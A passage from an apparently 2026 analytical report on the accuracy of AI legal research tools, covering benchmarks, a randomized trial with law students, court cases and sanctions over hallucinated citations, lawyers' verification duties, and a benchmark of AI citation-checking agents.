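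The size of the AI products' lead is less clear than the ranking. Vals AI reports that they beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and lost by 9 points where the lawyers did better. If the lawyers won the other quarter, AI would lead by about 21 points overall (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9). But the reported overall scores are only 5 to 9 points apart, so Vals AI must have calculated the margins on a different basis from the overall scores.

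These results seem hard to square with Legal Research Bench, where the best agents fail almost half the questions. The main reason is partial credit. In the 2025 report, graders gave an answer two of three points for accuracy if it reached the right conclusion with minor errors or omissions. They gave two of three points for authoritativeness if the sources were valid but weaker than those in the reference answer. An answer with both faults and perfect presentation would score 70%:

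0.5 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.70

That is slightly more than the lawyers' average. Under all-pass grading, the same answer would fail if the missing point or authority was required. On Legal Research Bench, partial credit roughly doubled Claude Opus 4.8's score.

The questions were also easier. One asked where to find the 2025–2026 limits on campaign contributions. Each question came with an instruction on where to look, such as "Search California primary law". The lawyers averaged about 23 minutes per question.

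Grading against a reference answer also favored longer responses. One question was whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofit organizations. The lawyers gave a short answer that cited the statute and one case but didn't explain the exceptions, and scored 18%. The AI products described the exceptions at length and scored 80% to 100%. A lawyer writing for a colleague might leave out such detail on purpose, although here the exceptions were part of the correct answer.

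The lawyers did better when a question depended on context. One question was about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker" in California. The lawyers understood that it concerned securities and scored 100%. The AI products' answers treated it as a real estate question or missed the right provisions, and scored between 3% and 80%. The lawyers also had fewer answers that scored zero, and their average was lower largely because their answers were incomplete rather than wrong. The report is therefore decent evidence that AI products could write fuller answers than busy lawyers to fairly routine questions, but weaker evidence that those answers were safer to rely on.

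On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, average scores were 14 points lower. All participants struggled with the only fifty-state survey. Vals AI suggests that a specialized survey tool should do much better, but the results of Afane and colleagues give some reason to doubt this.

### Vendors that stayed out

The report doesn't cover the largest legal research services. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and neither gave Legal Tech Monitor a reason. The legal research company vLex entered its product Vincent AI but withdrew it before publication. A spokesperson said the test wasn't designed for enterprise tools. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) also reports that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public.

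Vals AI allows every vendor to withdraw in this way, which probably makes companies more willing to join. But the published scores may overrepresent products that did well. Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

Magesh and colleagues tested products without asking vendors to approve the results, so no company could withdraw a bad score. But this also meant Thomson Reuters could refuse them access to its main product at first.

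### Law students with and without AI

Lawyers rarely hand over an AI answer unchanged, so the quality of the finished work depends on the person as well as the tool. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), first released as a preprint in March 2025, reports a randomized trial that tested people and AI tools together.

Researchers gave law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan six assignments typical of a junior lawyer's work. According to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, these were an email to a client, a legal memo, an analysis of a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit), a nondisclosure agreement, a motion to combine cases, and a persuasive letter about a clause that bars an employee from working for competitors.

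Each student did two assignments with Vincent AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two without AI. Vincent AI was a RAG tool built on GPT-4o that searched vLex's legal database. The o1-preview model reasoned at length before answering but had no legal database. A computer sorted the students into three groups that used the tools in different orders, so every assignment had students working under all three conditions. This design kept easy assignments and strong students from giving one tool a large advantage.

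Accounts of the trial report different sizes. Law Quadrangle (2025), the magazine of Michigan's law school, gives 127 students, and Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, which describes the journal version, gives 137. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists a planned sample of 153. The team filed that entry in December 2024, about six weeks after the trial ended, so it doesn't offer the protection of the Stanford study's preregistration.

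Law professors graded the work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism. They did not know which students had used AI. The students reported their own working times. The table gives the preprint's results, as LawSites (2025) reported them.

| | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on four of six assignments | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Time saved, on five of six assignments | 14–37% | 12–28% |
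| Gain in productivity | 38–115% | 34–140% |
| Hallucinations in the finished work | 3 | 11 |

The journal version reports productivity gains of 50% to 130%. Productivity here means quality divided by minutes, and the gains look larger than those in the other rows. Even combining o1-preview's largest quality gain with its largest time saving would raise productivity by only 78% (1.28 / 0.72), not 140%. One likely explanation is that the researchers calculated the ratio for each student and then averaged the ratios, which gives great weight to students who finished very quickly.

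The gains in quality came mostly from clarity, organization and professionalism. With o1-preview, the students' legal analysis also improved on three assignments. But the evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed. The only clear gain in accuracy came with o1-preview on the complaint, an assignment for which the students had been given a document containing everything they needed. Neither tool improved the quality of the nondisclosure agreement.

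An earlier trial found less benefit. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), students given GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their legal analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

### How many hallucinations reached the finished work

The coverage of the trial gives exact hallucination counts for the two AI conditions but not for the students who worked without AI. The preprint of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that these students had roughly the same number of hallucinations as those using Vincent AI. vLex, the company behind Vincent, claimed in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that its users hallucinated less than students without AI. Vincent users had only three hallucinations, so a difference of one or two either way would mean little.

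The gap between 3 and 11 could also be due to chance. If the two tools were equally prone to hallucination and each case were independent, a split at least this uneven among 14 cases would happen about 6% of the time. But the gap fits other evidence that access to sources reduces invented citations.

If 127 students took part, they produced about 250 pieces of work in each condition, so 11 hallucinations would affect at most about 4% of the work done with o1-preview. This is far below the rates Magesh and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. Many of the assignments needed few citations, and the students could correct or delete what the model wrote. The count covers only the finished work, so it doesn't show how many errors the students caught.

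Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the trial. OpenAI and vLex provided free access but no money.

### What these studies can show about current practice

The error rates in these studies are poor estimates for products on sale in December 2026. The Stanford study and the student trial date from 2024, and Vals AI collected its answers before the models now leading Legal Research Bench existed. Some of the tools searched only once, unlike current agents. Newer models also reason better about what they read, which should reduce the most common type of error in Westlaw's tool.

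The trial also included no practicing lawyers, whose results may differ from the students'. An experienced lawyer probably needs less help with organization and clarity, so the gains in quality may be smaller. Experienced lawyers may also spot a doubtful citation more easily, or may be too busy to look it up, and the trial can't show which effect is stronger.

The trial's separate grades are more likely to remain useful, because they show that AI can improve the organization and readability of legal work without clearly improving its accuracy. A supervisor who takes polished writing as a sign of careful research could therefore trust AI-assisted work too much.

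Schwarcz and three Minnesota colleagues have since run another trial, which Midwest Frontier AI dates to April 2026. Its roughly 100 students used AI to combine legal materials, apply rules and revise their analysis. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that those who used AI early in the process did better on later work even after they lost access to it, which surprised the researchers.

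## False citations in court filings

An error that nobody catches during drafting can end up in front of a judge. Court decisions about such errors are evidence of how people use AI in real disputes, where researchers don't choose the questions.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. According to Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the plaintiff's lawyers turned to ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these cases, the plaintiff's lawyers submitted what looked like copies of the opinions, also written by ChatGPT. On June 22, 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to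 pay $5,000 and to write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He penalized them for standing by the cases after the challenge as well as for the original mistake. In an earlier case, in May 2023, a court in Western Australia found that a man representing himself had cited fictitious authorities, possibly with help from AI.

### How many cases courts have found

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a database of court decisions about AI-invented material in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by November 23, 2026. The database covers decisions in which the court did more than mention AI briefly and found or implied that a party had used invented material. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged.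 Some entries record a warning but no penalty.

The total has more than tripled in about a year. Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported a total of 712 cases in December 2025. Liu and colleagues at Princeton have compiled more than 1,000 court filings with false citations, but their list includes Charlotin's data, so it doesn't independently confirm his count.

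The number of new cases may now be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. He also doesn't think there are that many cases overall.

Part of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The four quarterly counts total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the database held only 712 in December 2025. He therefore probably found many of the older cases months after the courts decided them. If the third-quarter count grows by 23%, it will match the first quarter's. The fourth-quarter count covers about 54 days and would reach about 200 by the end of the year at the same pace, so late additions are less likely to raise it to the first quarter's level.

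Counts for the United Kingdom are smaller. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had 100 entries by late October, including suspected and disputed ones. Lee, a barrister, knew of only two or three in February 2025. *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched judgments published in England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. Some of those cases involved AI-written witness statements, not legal research.

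### Who files them

Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, analyzed the 1,492 US entries in Charlotin's database in October 2026. People representing themselves were responsible for 885 of them (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The remaining 20 or so involved experts, judges, prosecutors and others. In Lee's UK collection, 64% of entries involved people representing themselves and 18% involved lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear.

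These shares don't show that lawyers make fewer errors, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents each group files. But people without a lawyer have more trouble checking citations. Liu and colleagues point out that these litigants have no access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. Lawyers explaining false citations to a court have blamed a lack of time.

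Senior lawyers make these mistakes too. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that an English Crown prosecutor had cited a made-up case to the High Court, apparently after an internet search returned an AI-written answer. Two senior judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the passage quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). In a £16 million High Court dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on an invented ruling attributed to a senior judge.

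Judges can pass on false citations too. In a California dog custody dispute, the trial court relied on fake cases in its order. The state's Court of Appeal held in March 2026 that a judge who relies in material part on fictional cases abuses the court's discretion, but that the man who appealed had forfeited this objection, as AALRR's *A Plaintiff, a Defendant and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap* explains. In October 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley questioned two federal judges about faulty rulings. *Citation Laundering* (Mixon, 2026) describes how fake cases gain legitimacy by appearing in real legal documents. A lawyer who finds an invented case in a genuine court order has good reason to believe the case exists.

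### From invented cases to misstated ones

A single search of a complete case database would have exposed the invented cases in *Mata*. In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (California Court of Appeal, 2025), most of the cited cases were real, but 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated.

Sylvia Noland sued the owners of two Los Angeles properties over her pay and lost without a trial. On appeal, she argued that the trial court should not have considered the owners' second motion for summary judgment, a request to decide a case without a trial. Her brief quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* as holding that a party can't repeat such a motion without new facts or law, even if the court denied the first one on procedural grounds. *Schimmel* is a real case, but it doesn't mention summary judgment, and the judges couldn't find the quoted words in any other case. Contrary to the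 invented quotation, the controlling authority, a 2005 California Supreme Court decision, allows trial judges to reconsider such rulings.

Noland's lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, had written first drafts, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and checked the results for errors with other AI programs. He did not read the enhanced briefs before filing them. The court ordered him to pay it $10,000 but awarded nothing to the opposing lawyers, partly because they had apparently not noticed the false quotations until the court asked Mostafavi to explain them. An opponent may also be making the same mistake, as in June 2026, when a federal judge in Mississippi sanctioned lawyers on both sides of one dispute.

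In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit found three false citations in a filing. All three referred to real authorities, and the errors came from Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, a tool made for lawyers. John Farris was appealing an increase in his sentence for having a leadership role in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel to create a first draft, which Howe then worked on for six hours. The judges first became suspicious because the file he submitted was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

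| Authority | Howe's account of it | What the judges found |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary to the Sentencing Guidelines | Mere presence or knowledge doesn't make someone a participant | The quoted words aren't there |
| *United States v. Washington* (2013) | The court reversed an increase on similar facts | The court upheld the increase, and the quoted words aren't there |
| *United States v. Anthony* (2002) | The court rejected an increase because nothing showed that the defendant directed anyone | The court rejected it over a counting method, the defendant had conceded a directing role, and the quoted words aren't there |

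All three would have passed a check that confirmed only that each authority existed. The Stanford researchers had found a similar error in an earlier Westlaw tool, which cited a Supreme Court case for the opposite of its holding.

Howe admitted that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not properly checked the draft. The judges didn't examine which documents CoCounsel had retrieved, so it is unclear whether the tool retrieved the two decisions but misstated them, or wrote about them without retrieving them. The judges refused to pay Howe for the appeal, replaced him and referred him for possible discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs.

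Other evidence suggests that misstatements of real cases are common, but not that they now outnumber invented ones. *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) analyzed cases up to mid-December 2025 and found that fabricated citations were the most frequent type, though misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also common. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, wrote that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law (Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026). Tools with search may be shifting errors in this direction by finding real cases and then describing them wrongly. Courts may also be reading the cited cases more carefully.

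Misstatements are also harder for lawyers to correct. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. In January, the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day that he had revised the brief with AI without checking the citations, and he filed a corrected version. In that version, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees.

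### The range of sanctions

Most US lawyers in the database did not have to pay anything, as far as its entries show. Vaquill AI found a dollar amount above $1 in 158 of the 587 entries involving lawyers. The median was $3,000, and 69 entries listed $5,000 or more. These amounts include both fines and orders to pay the other side's legal fees. About 20% of the 587 entries record a professional sanction, and some of those also list a dollar amount.

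Outcomes vary widely. Vaquill AI summarizes several of the orders in the table below. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes the Chicago case, and Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes the Nebraska case.

| Date | Case | What happened | Result for the lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | *People v. Crabill*, Colorado | A lawyer found the problem before a hearing, kept quiet and then blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served |
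| End of 2025 | Chicago Housing Authority case | A brief misrepresented the law 14 times | $10,000 for the lawyer and $49,500 for the firm |
| December 2025 and March 2026 | *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon | Lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law that rested on them | $110,204, the largest US amount in the database |
| February 2026 | *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit | A lawyer was not forthcoming about the errors | $2,500 |
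| June 2026 | *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit | Lawyers filed a correction without disclosing their AI use | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |
| Reported November 2026 | *Leiske v. Kidd*, Delaware | A lawyer corrected the punctuation but not the law | $2,500 for the lawyer and nothing for the firm |
| December 4, 2026 | *State v. Smith*, Nebraska | A criminal appeal brief cited two fictitious cases | The court removed the citations and related arguments and referred the lawyer for possible discipline |

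Some of this variation reflects how the lawyer behaved after the errors were discovered. In *Fletcher*, the court wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had accepted responsibility. The judges in *Lnu* said something similar about disclosing the errors and apologizing. The amounts are therefore a poor measure of how serious the original errors were.

Judges also disagree about how severe to be. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", while Judge Hamilton, in dissent, favored sanctions like those the court had imposed in other AI cases. Kegler Brown, a law firm, found a similar difference between *Farris* and *Dec v. Mullin*, which the Seventh Circuit decided four days earlier. Both courts agreed that lawyers must verify AI-generated work.

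### Whether sanctions deter

The number of known cases was still growing in early 2026, despite sanctions. Vaquill AI counted 4 US entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. According to UIC Law Library, federal courts dealt with 367 cases in 2025 and more than 225 in the first quarter of 2026. The Fifth Circuit (2026) wrote in *Fletcher* that the problem "is getting worse—not better". Liu and colleagues cite a February 2025 decision in which a federal court in Indiana concluded that lighter sanctions weren't deterring lawyers.

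The case counts don't show whether sanctions work. AI use grew along with the number of cases, which might have risen faster without penalties. Charlotin credits better technology for the apparent decline later in 2026.

The timing of individual cases is also hard to interpret. The California Court of Appeal published *Noland* in September 2025 as a warning to lawyers. Within three months, it had published orders about fabricated authority in *Schlichter v. Kennedy* (2025) and fabricated quotations in *Shayan v. Shakib* (2025). But appeals take months, so the lawyers may have filed those briefs before *Noland* came out.

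Repeated errors within the same case are better evidence that the threat of punishment doesn't always prevent false citations. Masnick (2026) reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US advocacy group, cited fake cases and then filed a corrected brief with more of them. By then they knew that someone would be checking, as did the lawyer in *Leiske*. Such cases may be unusual, though, because lawyers who correct a brief properly attract less attention.

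To measure deterrence, researchers would need to compare similar courts that respond differently to false citations, and count those citations the same way before and after a policy change. The existing databases weren't built for this. They record far more cases from courts whose decisions are easy to find, as Charlotin acknowledges about his US coverage.

### Why these counts give no error rate

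An error rate needs a denominator, such as the number of AI-assisted filings. Nobody has that number. The number of database entries depends on three things:

entries = AI-assisted filings × share with a false citation × share of those that a court detects and discusses

This is simplified because one decision can cover several filings, but hypothetical figures show how the number of entries can rise while AI-assisted filings become more reliable.

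| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Share with a false citation | 4% | 2% |
| Filings with a false citation | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that a court detects and discusses | 5% | 10% |
| Database entries | 200 | 1,000 |

The number of entries increases fivefold, even though the error rate per filing has halved. Courts still have more bad filings to deal with, so the count can reasonably indicate a growing burden. A falling count is equally ambiguous, because errors may have become rarer or harder to spot, or judges may have stopped writing about them.

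Detection has probably improved since 2023. Charlotin now finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and he has built software that checks references. He began only in 2025 and had to go back for older decisions, which may explain part of the jump in US lawyer cases from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. Detection also depends on luck. In *Farris*, one of the judges' reasons for looking closely was the name of Howe's file, which he could have changed.

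Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares the more than 955 US cases known to involve AI errors in filings with the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, which gives about one in 41,000. Clio, a legal software company, notes that the true number of errors is almost certainly higher because some go undetected. The 40 million also include cases in which nobody used AI and many that probably never involved a legal brief, so the ratio can't show how often an AI-assisted brief contains a false citation.

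The databases are also weak evidence about particular tools. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, 321 list the tool as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified", and only 117 name one. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, 14 mention Claude, and roughly 30 to 40 mention products sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may lead because more people use it. Legal products appear less often, but nobody can tell which tool is safer without knowing how many filings lawyers prepare with each.

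Sometimes it isn't clear that AI was involved. In *State v. Smith*, the lawyer admitted that two cited cases did not exist but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. The Nebraska Supreme Court didn't determine where the citations came from. Newsroom America points out that Axis Intelligence, which runs a separate tracker of AI incidents, nevertheless listed generative AI as the system involved. People also invented citations before these tools existed. Liu and colleagues found a 2009 federal decision that discusses an invented citation.

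The databases contain ordinary mistakes too. For an analysis published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, a researcher selected 117 cases involving US lawyers from Charlotin's data in 2025 but had to drop three, because two involved people representing themselves and one was a duplicate.

Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a proposal by Oliver Roberts to make courts report AI-related sanctions to a central office. This would produce a fuller count of sanctions, but it would still miss undetected errors and wouldn't show how many filings contained none. To estimate an error rate, researchers would have to check every citation in a random sample of filings. They would also need to know which filers had used AI, and they would need a comparable sample from before 2022 to show how often people made the same mistakes without it.

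## Checking citations: duties, methods and measured success

A lawyer can catch most false citations before filing by comparing each one with the opinion it names. Courts in the US and England expect this check whether or not the lawyer used AI. Software can do part of the checking, but it misses errors and raises many false alarms.

### The duty to check

In US federal courts, the duty to check citations comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under the current wording, a lawyer who signs a court paper certifies that they have made an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances" into what it says. The older wording, quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991), already covered the signature of "an attorney or party", so people without a lawyer have the same duty.

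The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' existing ethical duties to generative AI. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, but state ethics rules largely follow the association's model rules.

The English High Court of Justice said in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before they advise a client or address a court. The judges named the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' database of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable publishers. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as they answer for the work of a trainee.

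In *Ayinde*, a barrister for a homeless man wrote that the law "requires" a council to house an applicant while it reviews its decision, but under the statute the council "may" do so. She also cited *El Gendi v Camden*, [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin), a case that does not exist. The number belongs to a dispute about a charity's business rates. Reading one subsection would have exposed the first error, and one search of a free database would have exposed the second.

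### Why disclosing AI use is not enough

Some courts require filers to disclose that they used AI, but two large US states moved away from this in 2026. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), in force since June 1, sets a policy against mandatory disclosure because filers have the same duties whatever tools they use. Individual courts may still adopt an AI rule. The model text for such a rule requires filers who use AI to review the filing carefully and to certify, by signing it, that it contains no fabricated cases or statutes.

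The Supreme Court of Florida's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* changed the state's signature rule. Since June 15, 2026, everyone who signs a filing represents that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The amended rule replaces local orders on AI disclosure, which the court described as a "patchwork" in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026).

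England and Wales may take a similar course. According to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*, the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, proposed that pleadings and written arguments should need no AI declaration if they name the lawyer who takes responsibility for them. Lawyers would have to declare that they had not used AI to prepare witness statements for trial, but the council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), would exempt uses such as transcription and spell checking from any declaration. The council's project page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, lists no final report.

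A judge can learn from a disclosure how someone produced a document, but not whether its citations are right, because a lawyer who checked every case would file the same statement as one who checked none. Disclosure can help a court decide which filings to examine first, as the file name did in *Farris*, but it becomes less useful for that as more lawyers use AI.

Certifying accuracy comes closer to the real concern, although filers can sign a certificate without checking their citations. An article in the National Law Review (2026) argues that after-the-fact attestations "change paperwork, not practice" and proposes that filers hyperlink every citation to a reputable database or official website. Filers would have to find each case to link to it, which should stop most invented cases but would not stop misquotations or misstated holdings. Readers without a subscription also could not open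 links to Westlaw or Lexis.

### A full check of one citation

A brief in a US appeals court argued that hearing an appeal immediately would not "swallow the final judgment rule" or impose "institutional costs". (Under the final judgment rule, a party normally can't appeal until the trial court has finished with the case.) The brief cited "*Mohawk*, 130 S. Ct. at 608-09" for both phrases. Liu and colleagues published some of the steps that an agent running on GPT-5 took to check this citation.

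1. Does the case exist? The agent looked up "130 S. Ct. 608" in CourtListener and found nothing, because 608 is a page inside the opinion and not its first page. It then tried page 599 and found *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, a Supreme Court decision from 2009.
2. Do the name and number match? They did. An agent that had stopped after the first search might have called a real case fake.
3. Is the quotation exact? The agent found both phrases in the stored opinion and marked them as correct.
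4. Does the page support the claim? CourtListener's copy had no page numbers. At step 28 of the 30 it was allowed, the agent found a web document that placed "institutional costs" on page 608 but the "swallow" language on page 605. It left the pincite unresolved.
5. Is the case still good law? The agent did not check this, because the test did not include it.

A lawyer would need to do more on the third and fourth steps. The punctuation in the web document suggests that only "swallow" came from the Court's own opinion, and that a justice writing separately added "the final judgment rule". If so, the words are all in the file, but the Court did not write them together. The lawyer would open a copy with page numbers, check who wrote each phrase, and read enough of the surrounding text to judge whether the case supports the argument.

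A free database is enough for some of these steps.

| Step | CourtListener (free) | Westlaw or Lexis (paid) |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Usually, but a missing case may still be real | Yes, for nearly all published citations |
| Name and number | Yes, if it lists the case under that number | Yes |
| Quotation | Yes, if it has the text | Yes |
| Page and support | Only if its copy has the official page numbers | Yes, but someone must read the passage |
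| Good law | The reader must search later cases and statutes | A citator lists and labels later decisions |

Citators, such as Westlaw's KeyCite and Lexis's Shepard's, track what later courts did with a decision. They make the last step much faster, but their labels apply to whole cases and don't always show whether a particular point is still good law. For example, no court had overturned *Reynolds*, the case that Lexis+ AI cited for its outdated answer on abortion law.

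### How well software finds planted errors

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called LePhantomCite to measure how well AI can do this checking. Of its 1,300 short texts, 1,000 are excerpts from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT. The researchers planted false citations of all five kinds in half of these excerpts. The other 300 texts are model-written holdings from the study by Dahl and colleagues, and only 42 of those holdings were right.

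Five models checked 390 of the texts, first without tools and then as agents. The agents could search CourtListener and the web, open opinions and search inside them. They kept a running list of every citation, quotation and holding, and marked each as correct, false or pending. Each agent had up to 30 steps per text. Half of the texts contained at most two citations. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, with Claude Opus 4.8.

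Precision here is the share of flagged passages that are false, and recall is the share of false passages that the checker flags. F1 combines the two, as in LegalCiteBench.

| Model | Precision, no tools | Recall, no tools | Precision, agent | Recall, agent | F1, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | not tested | not tested | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 | 36.9% | 58.2% | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% |
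| Qwen3.6-27B | 45.9% | 31.5% | 28.9% | 65.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 14.9% | 30.7% | 21.1% | 55.1% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.3% | 43.5% | 16.9% | 66.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 35.1% | 12.0% | 41.1% | 18.6% |

Tools raised recall for all five models but lowered precision for three. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-8B had a lower F1 with tools than without, because their extra false alarms outweighed the additional errors they detected.

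The GPT-5 agent finds more false passages than Claude Code but also raises more false alarms. For every 100 false passages, the GPT-5 agent would find 84 and raise about 122 false alarms, while Claude Code would find 63 and raise about 20. Claude Code has the higher F1, but that doesn't make it the better choice for a lawyer who most fears missing an error.

The next table shows recall for each kind of false citation.

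| Kind | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched name | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pincite | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented holding | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The published percentages suggest that the perfect scores rest on 88 examples, so the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. The planted non-existent cases were also easier to catch than many that language models invent, because the researchers cited series of law reports that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", while a language model usually names a real series. The altered quotations were probably harder to catch than the errors AI tools make in practice, because the researchers changed only a word or two. In *Noland*, the lawyer's AI tools had made up whole sentences.

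Most of the misrepresented holdings came from the 300 model-written statements, 86% of which were false. A checker that marked every statement in that format as false would have scored well on them, so recall for misrepresented holdings might be lower in ordinary briefs.

An earlier draft by Liu and colleagues, from May 2026, reported 82.8% recall, 47.6% precision and an F1 of 60.5% for the GPT-5 agent. The agent caught 18.2% of wrong pincites, about a third of the later figure. Pincite recall therefore seems to depend heavily on the details of the test.

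### Why the agents missed errors and raised false alarms

The published percentages imply that the test contained 314 false passages and that the GPT-5 agent missed 49 of them. Of those misses, 25 were wrong pincites and 22 were misrepresented holdings.

Missing page numbers, the cause Liu and colleagues emphasize, explain only some of the pincite errors, because about 80% of the opinions the agents retrieved had usable text and page numbers. Pincite recall also ranged from 18.9% to 52.8% among the five models using the same tools, so some agents probably didn't look for the page even when they could have found it.

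The step limit caused 18 of the 49 misses. The GPT-5 agent ran out of steps on 29.5% of the texts, often after wasting some. In 39.7% of the texts, it looked up the same citation more than once. When a search found nothing, it tended to repeat the search instead of concluding that the case was false. About 15 more misses came from unreliable behavior, such as stopping early or overlooking part of a citation, though a note in the paper marks that figure for updating.

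Gaps in CourtListener cause agents to flag genuine citations as false. The test included 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find, many because they used a Westlaw or Lexis number. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as false, the GPT-5 agent 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. The better agents checked other sources before deciding. In one case, the GPT-5 agent found a court document that cited the same unpublished decision and accepted the citation as real.

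These gaps explain only a small part of the GPT-5 agent's false alarms. It flagged 33 of the missing citations, but its precision implies roughly 380 false alarms, or about one per text. The rest must have other causes, such as the agent doubting quotations, pages and holdings that were correct.

Some of the apparent false alarms were correct, because the agents had found 17 mistakes that lawyers made in the original briefs, including "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe* and a misquoted phrase from a patent case. Liu and colleagues corrected the answer key for these. They reviewed the GPT-5 agent's false alarms about non-existent cases, names and quotations, but not those about pincites and holdings. The unreviewed alarms may include more human errors, in which case the agents' true precision is somewhat higher than measured.

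### Precision falls when errors are rare

About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark are false (1,107 of 4,499), far more than in a typical brief. Liu and colleagues chose a high share to give the checkers enough errors to find. When false citations are rarer, a checker has fewer errors to catch but just as many opportunities for false alarms, so its precision falls.

At the benchmark's error rate, the GPT-5 agent's results imply roughly 40 false alarms for every 100 sound citations, and Claude Code's imply roughly 6. The table applies these rates to a brief with 100 citations and assumes that recall stays the same.

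| False citations in the brief | GPT-5 agent: errors found | GPT-5 agent: false alarms | GPT-5 agent: precision | Claude Code: errors found | Claude Code: false alarms | Claude Code: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (as in the test) | 21 | 30 | 41% | 16 | 5 | 76% |
| 5 | 4 | 38 | 10% | 3 | 6 | 34% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% | 0.6 | 6 | 9% |

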